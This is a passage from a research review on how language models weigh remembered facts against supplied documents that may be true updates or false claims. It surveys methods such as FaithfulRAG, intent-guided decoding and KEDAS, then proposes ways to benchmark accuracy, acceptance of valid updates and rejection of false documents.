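*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's memory to find the relevant parts of a document. The model lists the information needed to answer the question, writes a short passage from memory, and splits that passage into separate facts. A second program converts these facts and small chunks of the document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then selects the five chunks closest to the facts. The model drafts an answer from these chunks, checks whether they are sufficient, and uses the full document if they are not.

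The signal, similarity of meaning, shows that a chunk and a remembered fact concern the same thing, but not which is true. For example, "The prime minister is Keir Starmer" and "The prime minister is Andy Burnham" would probably be close in meaning. The model chooses between such claims in its written reasoning, under instructions to answer from the selected chunks.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can fail. The question is what happens when a meteorite makes a planet rotate faster. Faster rotation shortens the planet's day, but an invented passage claims that gravity becomes stronger. The facts the model recalled were about angular momentum, not gravity. The model then found "no conflicting information" and gave the passage's answer, which the test counts as correct.

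When wrong names replaced the correct ones in documents, FaithfulRAG raised Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with the documents from 67.8% to 79.9% on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, and from 69.5% to 86.3% on SQuAD. With unaltered documents, the gain was just over 1 point on each. These results show that the model reads documents better, but not that it is better at judging whether they are true, since rejecting a false document would have lowered its score.

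The error analysis is still useful because it shows that weakening a model's memory does not by itself help it find the right statement in a text. On MuSiQue, context-aware decoding, a simpler method that like DeCK contrasts the model with and without the document, reduced how often the model kept its stored answer from 13.6% to 8.8% of cases. But the model picked the wrong answer from the document more often (10.8% of cases, up from 5.2%). With FaithfulRAG, the two error rates were 7.4% and 6.0%.

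### Intent-guided decoding: truth or obedience to the text

A user who asks for the truth and one who asks what a document states may need different answers to the same question. Intent-guided decoding, which Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, introduced in August 2026, builds this difference into the choice of each token. It works as follows:

1. The model processes the user's full prompt, a version that tells it to follow a relevant snippet of the document, and three versions that ask for an answer from memory alone.
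2. In some cases the method gives the answer from memory outright. The three memory versions must largely agree, rate that answer at least three times as likely per token as the document's, and the full prompt must not favour the document's answer.
3. In all other cases, the method adjusts the probabilities wherever the document and memory versions disagree:

p_final ∝ p_user × (p_document / p_memory)^λ

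A positive λ favours the document and a negative one favours memory. The sign depends on the user's request and on how confident each version is:

odds of favouring the document = [d / (1 − d)] × (r_document / r_memory)

The value of r ranges from 0, when a version spreads its probability evenly over its 16 most likely tokens, to 1, when it puts all of it on one token. When the user asks for an answer strictly from the document, the researchers set d to 0.9, so the odds start at 9 to 1 for the document. When the user asks for the truth, they set d to 0.3, so the odds start at 7 to 3 against it.

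The table shows average accuracy on three question sets with true documents and three with false ones. When the document is false, the correct answer in strict mode is the one in the document, and in truth mode it is the true answer. "Ordinary" means the same prompt without the correction.

| Model and request | True document, ordinary | True document, corrected | False document, ordinary | False document, corrected |
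|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, truth | 84.7 | 82.3 | 17.3 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, strict | 84.3 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, truth | 83.7 | 79.7 | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, strict | 83.1 | 81.7 | 78.4 | 82.3 |

Asking for the truth was not enough on its own. Qwen3 answered only 17.3% of the questions correctly when the document was false, compared with 70.3% with no document. The correction recovered most of this loss. In truth mode, it lowered accuracy on true documents by 2.4 to 4.8 points across the five models tested.

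The signals do not include the document's date or source, and confidence does not show whether a memory is correct or out of date. In truth mode, the method favours the document's version only if the model's confidence in it is more than 2.3 times its confidence in memory. Since r cannot exceed 1, this is impossible once memory's r is above 0.43. A model with data from 2024 might be very sure that Keir Starmer is prime minister, and the correction would then push it towards "Starmer" even if the prompt contained November's press release naming Andy Burnham. The model could still answer "Burnham" if the full prompt favoured him strongly enough, but the correction would make this valid update less likely.

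Jin and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed setting suits every case. Lowering d in truth mode improves results with false documents but worsens them with true ones. Using one memory prompt instead of three raised Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy with true documents from 81.4% to 85.5% but lowered its accuracy with false ones from 73.7% to 54.5%. GPT-5 found a supporting snippet in 99% of the true documents, compared with 83% for a simple word-matching program, but using its snippets made the final answers slightly less accurate. The test prompts also state what the user wants, whereas someone who just asks who the prime minister is does not specify a mode.

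### KEDAS: training a model to use a store of edits

*Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KEDAS, which assumes that its updates are correct and so does not judge documents. KEDAS trains a small adapter once to answer questions using supplied edits. Later edits go into a separate store and require no more training. Another model rewrites each edit as a question and answer, a plain statement, and a statement that uses alternative names, such as "MSFT" for Microsoft.

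When KEDAS receives a question, a search program finds eight candidate entries and a classifier removes the irrelevant ones. If any remain, the model answers with the adapter switched on and up to three of the entries in its prompt. Otherwise, the original model answers without the adapter or any entries, which protects its accuracy on unrelated questions.

Tang and colleagues tested KEDAS on CRAFT, their dataset of recent Chinese statistics and company accounts. With Llama 3.1 8B, it gave the new answer in more than 99% of cases. In three of four tests of answers that should stay the same, none changed. In the fourth, on company accounts, only 62.5% stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to the classifier. Without the classifier, the share of unchanged answers to general questions fell from 100% to about 10%.

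These are real facts, unlike the invented edits in most other tests, but they were too new and specialised for the models to have learned. Llama 3.1 could answer at most 0.3% of the questions beforehand, so the edits had few firmly stored answers to replace. On older datasets, the method did not distinguish true edits from false ones. Llama 3.1 accepted 99.8% of edits based on recent Wikidata facts and 98.3% of counterfactual ones.

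The classifier checks only whether an entry is relevant, so the user gets the old answer if it misses a relevant entry and a false answer if the entry it selects is false. Accuracy therefore depends on who can write to the store. This is reasonable for a company that maintains its own records, but it leaves judging the evidence to whoever checks the entries.

### Does any method improve all three?

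A method that solves the problem should improve accuracy from memory, acceptance of valid updates and rejection of false ones. DeCK, FaithfulRAG and intent-guided decoding leave the weights alone and do not add to what a model can recall. KEDAS sends unrelated questions to the original model, and Context-DPO left TruthfulQA scores roughly where they were. Only Knowledgeable-R1 shows gains on memory, true documents and false documents in one experiment. These are its results for Qwen2.5 7B on multi-hop questions with one false fact, in per cent:

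| Training | No document | True document | False document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 65.7 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 32.0 | 77.6 | 26.9 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 36.2 | 75.1 | 43.9 |

All three scores rose from the starting point, which is good evidence that improving one need not lower the others. But the gain in memory may be partly superficial. The scoring requires an exact match, so a model can improve by learning the expected form of an answer, and ordinary reinforcement learning also raised the memory score by 5 points. The trained model also did better with a false document than with none, which is odd. Each passage has only one false fact, so the model may have used the true ones around it. It may also have learned to recognise ConFiQA's replaced names, because the training and test passages came from the same dataset.

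The larger gap is that none of the true documents in this experiment reported that a fact had recently changed. They only supplied facts that the model did not know or had wrong, so whenever a document contradicted a correct memory in training, the document was false. A model could learn from this to trust its firmest memories over any document, and would then give the wrong answer after a change of prime minister. The paper mentions the possibility of a new capital city and gives document-based answers extra weight for that reason, but it does not test such a change. None of the six methods has been tested on a mix of true reports that a well-remembered fact has changed and equally plausible false ones.

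## How to measure accuracy and updating together

A useful test of updating needs both true and false documents, so that a model cannot do well by accepting all of them or ignoring all of them. It also needs questions with no document, because accuracy methods are supposed to improve how accurately a model answers from memory. Existing benchmarks each cover some of these cases.

### Four combinations of memory and evidence

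How a model should respond to a document depends on whether its stored answer is correct and whether the document supports the correct answer. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, the paper on Knowledgeable-R1, labels the four possible cases, and *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) uses a similar division for systems that retrieve documents. The table applies the four cases to the question of who is British prime minister in December 2026. The document is either the government's November press release, which names Andy Burnham, or the June newspaper article, which names Keir Starmer.

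| | November press release | June article |
|---|---|---|
| Model has stored "Burnham" | Answer "Burnham" | Keep "Burnham" and mention that the article is out of date |
| Model has stored "Starmer" | Change to "Burnham" | Decline to name the current prime minister, or state only that Starmer held the office in June |

The hardest case is when both the memory and the document are wrong. *Divide-Then-Align* recommends that the model decline to answer. If the two wrong answers differ, that is a warning, but here both are Starmer, so only the article's date gives the model a reason for doubt. Instructing it to decline may not be enough. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which a plausible wrong name replaced the right one, and found that prompting them to decline failed.

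The design also includes questions with no document, which measure accuracy from memory, and questions with an irrelevant document or about facts that no edit should affect, which measure side effects. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) proposes that a model given irrelevant text should still answer correctly if it could do so without the text. Models often fail this standard. According to *UniKnow* (2025), Llama 3 70B declined to answer 43.3% of questions when it had the answer in memory but the text was uninformative.

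Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQuAKE-Remastered*, likewise argue that tests of knowledge editing should include unedited facts while the edits are present, since most questions in real use concern facts that nobody has edited. They found that existing methods often retrieve an irrelevant edit and answer from it.

### What existing tests cover

Besides MQuAKE and CRAFT, three benchmarks cover parts of this design. HalluEditBench (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*) tests edits only on facts that a model has got wrong. RippleEdits (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*) tests what else changes after an edit. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also tests how edits spread, from broad concepts down to specific facts.

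| Test | Supplied facts | Stored answers beforehand | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF | Invented | Right, at least for GPT-J | Rewards accepting falsehoods |
| MQuAKE-T | Real changes, 2021–2023 | Old or new, depending on the model | Many models already have the new facts |
| CRAFT | Recent official figures | Almost none | Little to overturn |
| HalluEditBench | True | Wrong | No false facts to reject |
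| RippleEdits | Half recent and true, half invented | Mixed | Scores only edits that worked |
| KnowledgeSmith | Invented | Mixed | Many scores close to guessing |

Unlike ClashEval, none of these gives a model credit for rejecting a false document.

MQuAKE also contains errors that can lower scores for reasons unrelated to updating. Zhong, Lu and colleagues audited the original 3,000-case version of MQuAKE-CF and found 672 cases in which all three wordings of the question leave out a step. In one, the question is which religion Albert Mohler follows, but the intended question is about his employer's religion. An edit that gives him a new employer changes the expected answer but not the correct answer to the question as written. The AS Monaco question that Bi and colleagues used seems to have the same fault, because it doesn't mention the club's sport.

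Edits can also interfere with one another. When all 3,000 cases are active at once, 998 of them contain a step that was supposed to be unedited but is changed by an edit from another case. A few edits contradict each other. For example, one changes the manufacturer of the Ford Mustang to Nintendo, and another changes it to Fiat.

MQuAKE-T uses real changes in facts, which avoids the problem of false edits, but those changes are now old. Tang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B could already answer 46% of its questions and Mistral 7B could answer 76%, so much of the test measures memory for these models.

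Tang and colleagues built CRAFT to avoid this. It contains monthly figures from China's National Bureau of Statistics for July 2024 to June 2025, and the 2023 and 2024 accounts of 390 listed companies. Anyone can use the published scripts to rebuild it for a later period. Some questions require the model to combine two new facts, such as working out a company's debt ratio from its assets and liabilities. But CRAFT hardly tests whether a model replaces old answers, since none of the five models Tang's team checked knew more than 1.8% of the facts beforehand. Each figure also belongs to a particular month or year, so a new figure does not make an earlier one false. The dataset is only in Chinese.

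HalluEditBench tests whether edits can replace wrong answers that a model already gives. Huang and colleagues collected more than 12,000 wrong answers from each of three models and tested edits on about 2,000 per model, so accuracy before editing is zero by design. On three older datasets, Llama 2 7B answered between 37% and 61% of the questions correctly before any edit. Starting accuracy matters because one form of fine-tuning that scored 100% on the older datasets corrected only about 60% of the verified errors in Llama 2 and Mistral.

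HalluEditBench also tests whether edited models keep the corrected answer while a user denies it for up to ten turns. Stating the fact in the prompt was among the best ways to correct errors but among the least robust to denial. Since every edit in the benchmark is true and every stored answer is wrong, a model that accepted any edit would still do well on the corrections. HalluEditBench and CRAFT both count the answer to an unrelated question as preserved if it stays the same, even if it was wrong before the edit.

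### Measuring how an edit spreads

RippleEdits has six criteria, which Cohen and colleagues illustrate with an invented edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores for two editing methods on 100 edits about well-known subjects (in per cent):

| What the test checks | Example | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is also the new sibling's sibling | 21.0 | 18.8 |
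| Facts about the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 48.2 | 25.6 |
| Questions that reach the subject indirectly | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Other names for the subject | The siblings of Prince under his full name | 100.0 | 13.1 |
| Existing entries | Tyka Nelson is still his sibling | 100.0 | 7.4 |
| Other facts about the subject | His mother stays the same | 59.7 | 22.0 |

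AlphaEdit averages 55% over the six, but that average describes none of them well. The edit works perfectly when the question uses a different name, and fails completely when the question refers to Prince through his record label.

Cohen and colleagues note that the tests reach only two steps from the edited fact, leave out paraphrases of the edit, and do not check distant facts, such as whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland. In-context editing got the best scores, but its prompts began with "Imagine that", which presents the new fact as a hypothesis. A model could follow such a prompt and still reject the same fact in a news report.

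KnowledgeSmith measures the conflict rate of edited models, which most editing tests do not. This is the share of questions on which an edited model supports incompatible statements, for instance that Paris is the capital of Germany in one context and of France in another. Luo, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o arrange facts from biology, economics, history and physics into broad concepts, intermediate topics and specific facts. They then changed facts at each level and asked six types of question.

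The results are hard to interpret because the accuracies plotted for all three levels are below 24%, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. Yet the paper describes edits to specific facts as reaching near-perfect accuracy. Differences of a few points between such low scores are weak evidence about how knowledge spreads. Open-ended questions, or a comparison with the unedited model on the same options, would give clearer results.

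### Keeping the questions the same

Before sorting questions into the four cases, researchers need to find out what the model has stored. Asking one question is not enough, because Huang and colleagues found that models could answer some questions about their verified "errors" correctly when the wording changed. It is better to ask each question several times, in several wordings and without a document. Researchers should also score each wording separately. Zhong and colleagues count a MQuAKE case as correct if the model gets any of three wordings right, so a model with an independent 50% chance on each would score 87.5%.

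Accuracy methods also complicate the measurement of updating because they change which stored answers are right. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong from memory and corrects 32 of them when it reads a true document, so its rate of warranted revision is 80%. An accuracy method then fixes 10 of those 32 in memory. The model now has 30 wrong answers and corrects 22 of them, or 73%. The rate has fallen by 7 points, although the model still answers the same questions correctly after reading the documents.

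The two-turn test by Ma and colleagues is vulnerable to this effect because it defines both rates by the model's own first answers. Sorting the questions once, by the unmodified model's answers, and using the same groups for every version avoids it.

RippleEdits has a similar problem because it scores only edits that succeeded, and uses only follow-up questions that the model could answer before the edit. For one set of edits, this left 29% of the questions for GPT-2 and 55% for GPT-3. A method that succeeds only on easy facts may then be tested on easier follow-up questions. For this reason, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does not draw a stronger conclusion from its RippleEdits scores. Reporting results on all edits, with failed ones counted as failures, would make comparisons fairer.

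### Separating resistance from other failures

The study by Bi and colleagues could not fully separate a pull towards memory from poorer reading, reasoning or formatting. Four additions to their test would help:

- Ask the same questions with documents that agree with the stored answer. If the score falls here too, the method makes the model worse at handling documents in general.
- Supply facts for which the model has no stored answer. When a document agrees with memory, the model can answer without reading it, so agreeing documents cannot show whether it still reads well. CRAFT is useful here precisely because models have so few competing answers.
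- Ask multi-hop questions without any edits. A drop would point to weaker reasoning.
- Count the old answer, other wrong answers, refusals and badly formatted replies separately. Only a rise in the old answer is direct evidence of a pull towards memory.

Counting replies that give neither the old nor the new answer can change the interpretation of results considerably. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA after in-context editing. The model declined to answer in 71% of them and gave the old answer in only 11%. After editing with ROME, the figures were 45% and 20.5%. Wu and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus gave neither its stored answer nor the document's in 10% of cases where only the stored answer was right.

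The main set of questions should cover real changes that happened after the model's training data ends, such as new office-holders, with a date and a source for each. Each true report of a change should be paired with a false report of similar length, style and plausibility. Some false reports should describe changes that never happened, because otherwise a model could score well by believing every report of a change. The reports should also contain clues to their reliability, such as dates and sources, because without them even an ideal reasoner would sometimes believe the wrong report.

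When an update edits the model's weights, the question set should include the negated and true-or-false questions that Liu, Xu and colleagues used, since edited models often fail them. The prompt should state that the user wants the true answer, and questions that ask only what a document states need a separate score.

### Strength, calibration and uncertainty

Many methods for improving accuracy have a strength setting, such as α in ITI. Results at a single value may be unusually good or bad. Testing several values shows whether a weaker setting keeps most of the accuracy gain while doing less harm to the model's ability to update its knowledge.

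How new facts are supplied can matter just as much. In the April 2024 version of their study, Bi and colleagues found that ICD lowered the 7B Llama 2's score from 64.1% to 60.6% with in-context editing, but from 36.8% to 6.9% with MeLLo. The first test alone would have made ICD look nearly harmless.

Measuring calibration before and after applying an accuracy method would test the proposed explanation that these methods make models reject more true reports by making them overconfident. Suppose a model's accuracy when answering from memory rises from 60% to 65%, while its average confidence rises from 70% to 90%. Its overconfidence has grown from 10 percentage points to 25, as the explanation predicts. If confidence rose only in line with accuracy and the model still rejected more true reports, the cause would have to be something else. Researchers should measure calibration separately for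 facts that expire and facts that do not, because a model could be well calibrated on average while being too sure of office-holders and not sure enough of birthplaces.

Confidence intervals help show which differences between models are larger than sampling error. In ClashEval, the 95% intervals for how often a model adopts a correct document's answer are nearly identical for Claude 3 Opus (87.9 to 92.3%) and GPT-4o (88.1 to 92.3%), so the test does not distinguish them on this measure. The intervals for how often a model keeps a correct stored answer are far apart, at 55.0 to 61.9% for Opus and 29.3 to 35.8% for GPT-4o. A test needs about 250 questions for each case to measure a rate near 80% to within 5 points either way.

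### When a gain in accuracy is worth a loss in updating

Three rates determine how often a model is right in use. A is its accuracy when the prompt brings no new claim. U is the share of valid updates it accepts. R is the share of false notices it rejects, counting only cases where it then gives the right answer. If a share c of questions come with a valid update and a share m with a false notice, then

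overall accuracy = (1 − c − m)A + cU + mR

Suppose an accuracy method raises A from 0.60 to 0.65 and lowers U from 0.80 to 0.60, and there are no false notices. The overall accuracy is then:

| Questions with a valid update | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.0% | 64.8% |
| 20% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 40% | 68.0% | 63.0% |

The method gains 5 points on the questions without an update and loses 20 on the questions with one. It therefore pays only if

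0.05(1 − c) > 0.20c

which means that c must be below 20%. Because c tends to rise as a model's training data age, the same method could help at release and do harm two years later.

False notices change the limit. If 10% of questions come with one, and the method also raises R from 0.40 to 0.50, the condition becomes

0.05(0.90 − c) + 0.10 × 0.10 > 0.20c

and the limit rises to 22%. The better rejection of false notices helps the method only a little, because they are rare in this example.

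The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a valid update is three times as bad as any other error, as it might be for a medicine safety notice, the limit when there are no false notices falls from 20% to about 8%.

The limit is also uncertain because the measurements behind it are. Suppose the 5-point gain in A comes from 1,000 questions, where the method corrected 80 wrong answers and made 30 correct answers wrong. Comparing the two versions question by question gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 7 points for the gain. Even if the loss in U were known exactly, the limit on c could be anywhere from 13% to 26%. A developer who expects c to be about 20% cannot tell from this test whether the method is worth using.

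### One score or several

A single score lets a developer weigh gains against losses when choosing between two versions, and reinforcement learning needs one to maximise. If the developer can estimate c and m from the product's own records, overall accuracy is the right score for that choice. A single score also prevents researchers from reporting only the measure on which their method does best.

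Without such records, evaluators can combine scores in more neutral ways. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often AI agents break correct work after mistaken criticism and how often they fix faulty work after valid criticism. It combines the two as balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of case equal weight, and as an expected loss from errors. An agent that ignored all criticism and one that always gave in would both have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

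Tang and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which penalises uneven results. On one dataset, a method scored 98.5% for accepting edits, 43.5% for leaving other answers unchanged and 64.4% for related questions. Its ordinary average is 68.8%, but its harmonic mean is 61.7%.

However, the choice of weights can decide which method wins. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) tested three methods on 800 medical questions. It measured how often a model corrected a wrong answer after valid evidence, and combined this with how often it kept a right answer under pressure without evidence:

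| Method | Corrected wrong answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 98.0% | 35.7% |
| PBT | 78.4% | 68.4% |
| R-FT | 59.7% | 90.0% |

R-FT has the best overall score but the worst correction rate. If the overall score is the share of all questions handled properly, and 20% of each method's first answers were wrong, then R-FT kept about 98% of its right answers and DuET-PD about 20%. If both methods kept right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates on a set where 80% of first answers were wrong, the ranking would reverse, with DuET-PD scoring 82% and R-FT 67%.

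Publishing A, U and R separately avoids this, because each developer can then put their own expected shares of valid and false notices into the formula. The formula leaves out how often the model declines to answer when both sources are wrong, so that rate should be published too.

Results are most informative when they also include plots of U against A, and U against R, at several strengths of each method. Many methods may only make a model more or less willing to change its answer, which raises U and lowers R, or the reverse. A prompt that tells the unmodified model to be more or less sceptical of documents could do the same with almost no extra work, so its results belong on the same plots. If the prompt can match every combination of scores that a method reaches, the method has not made the model better at telling true reports from false ones. A method does improve this ability if the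 model accepts more true reports while rejecting the same share of false ones. If A does not fall either, developers would have good reason to prefer that method whatever shares of valid and false notices they expect.
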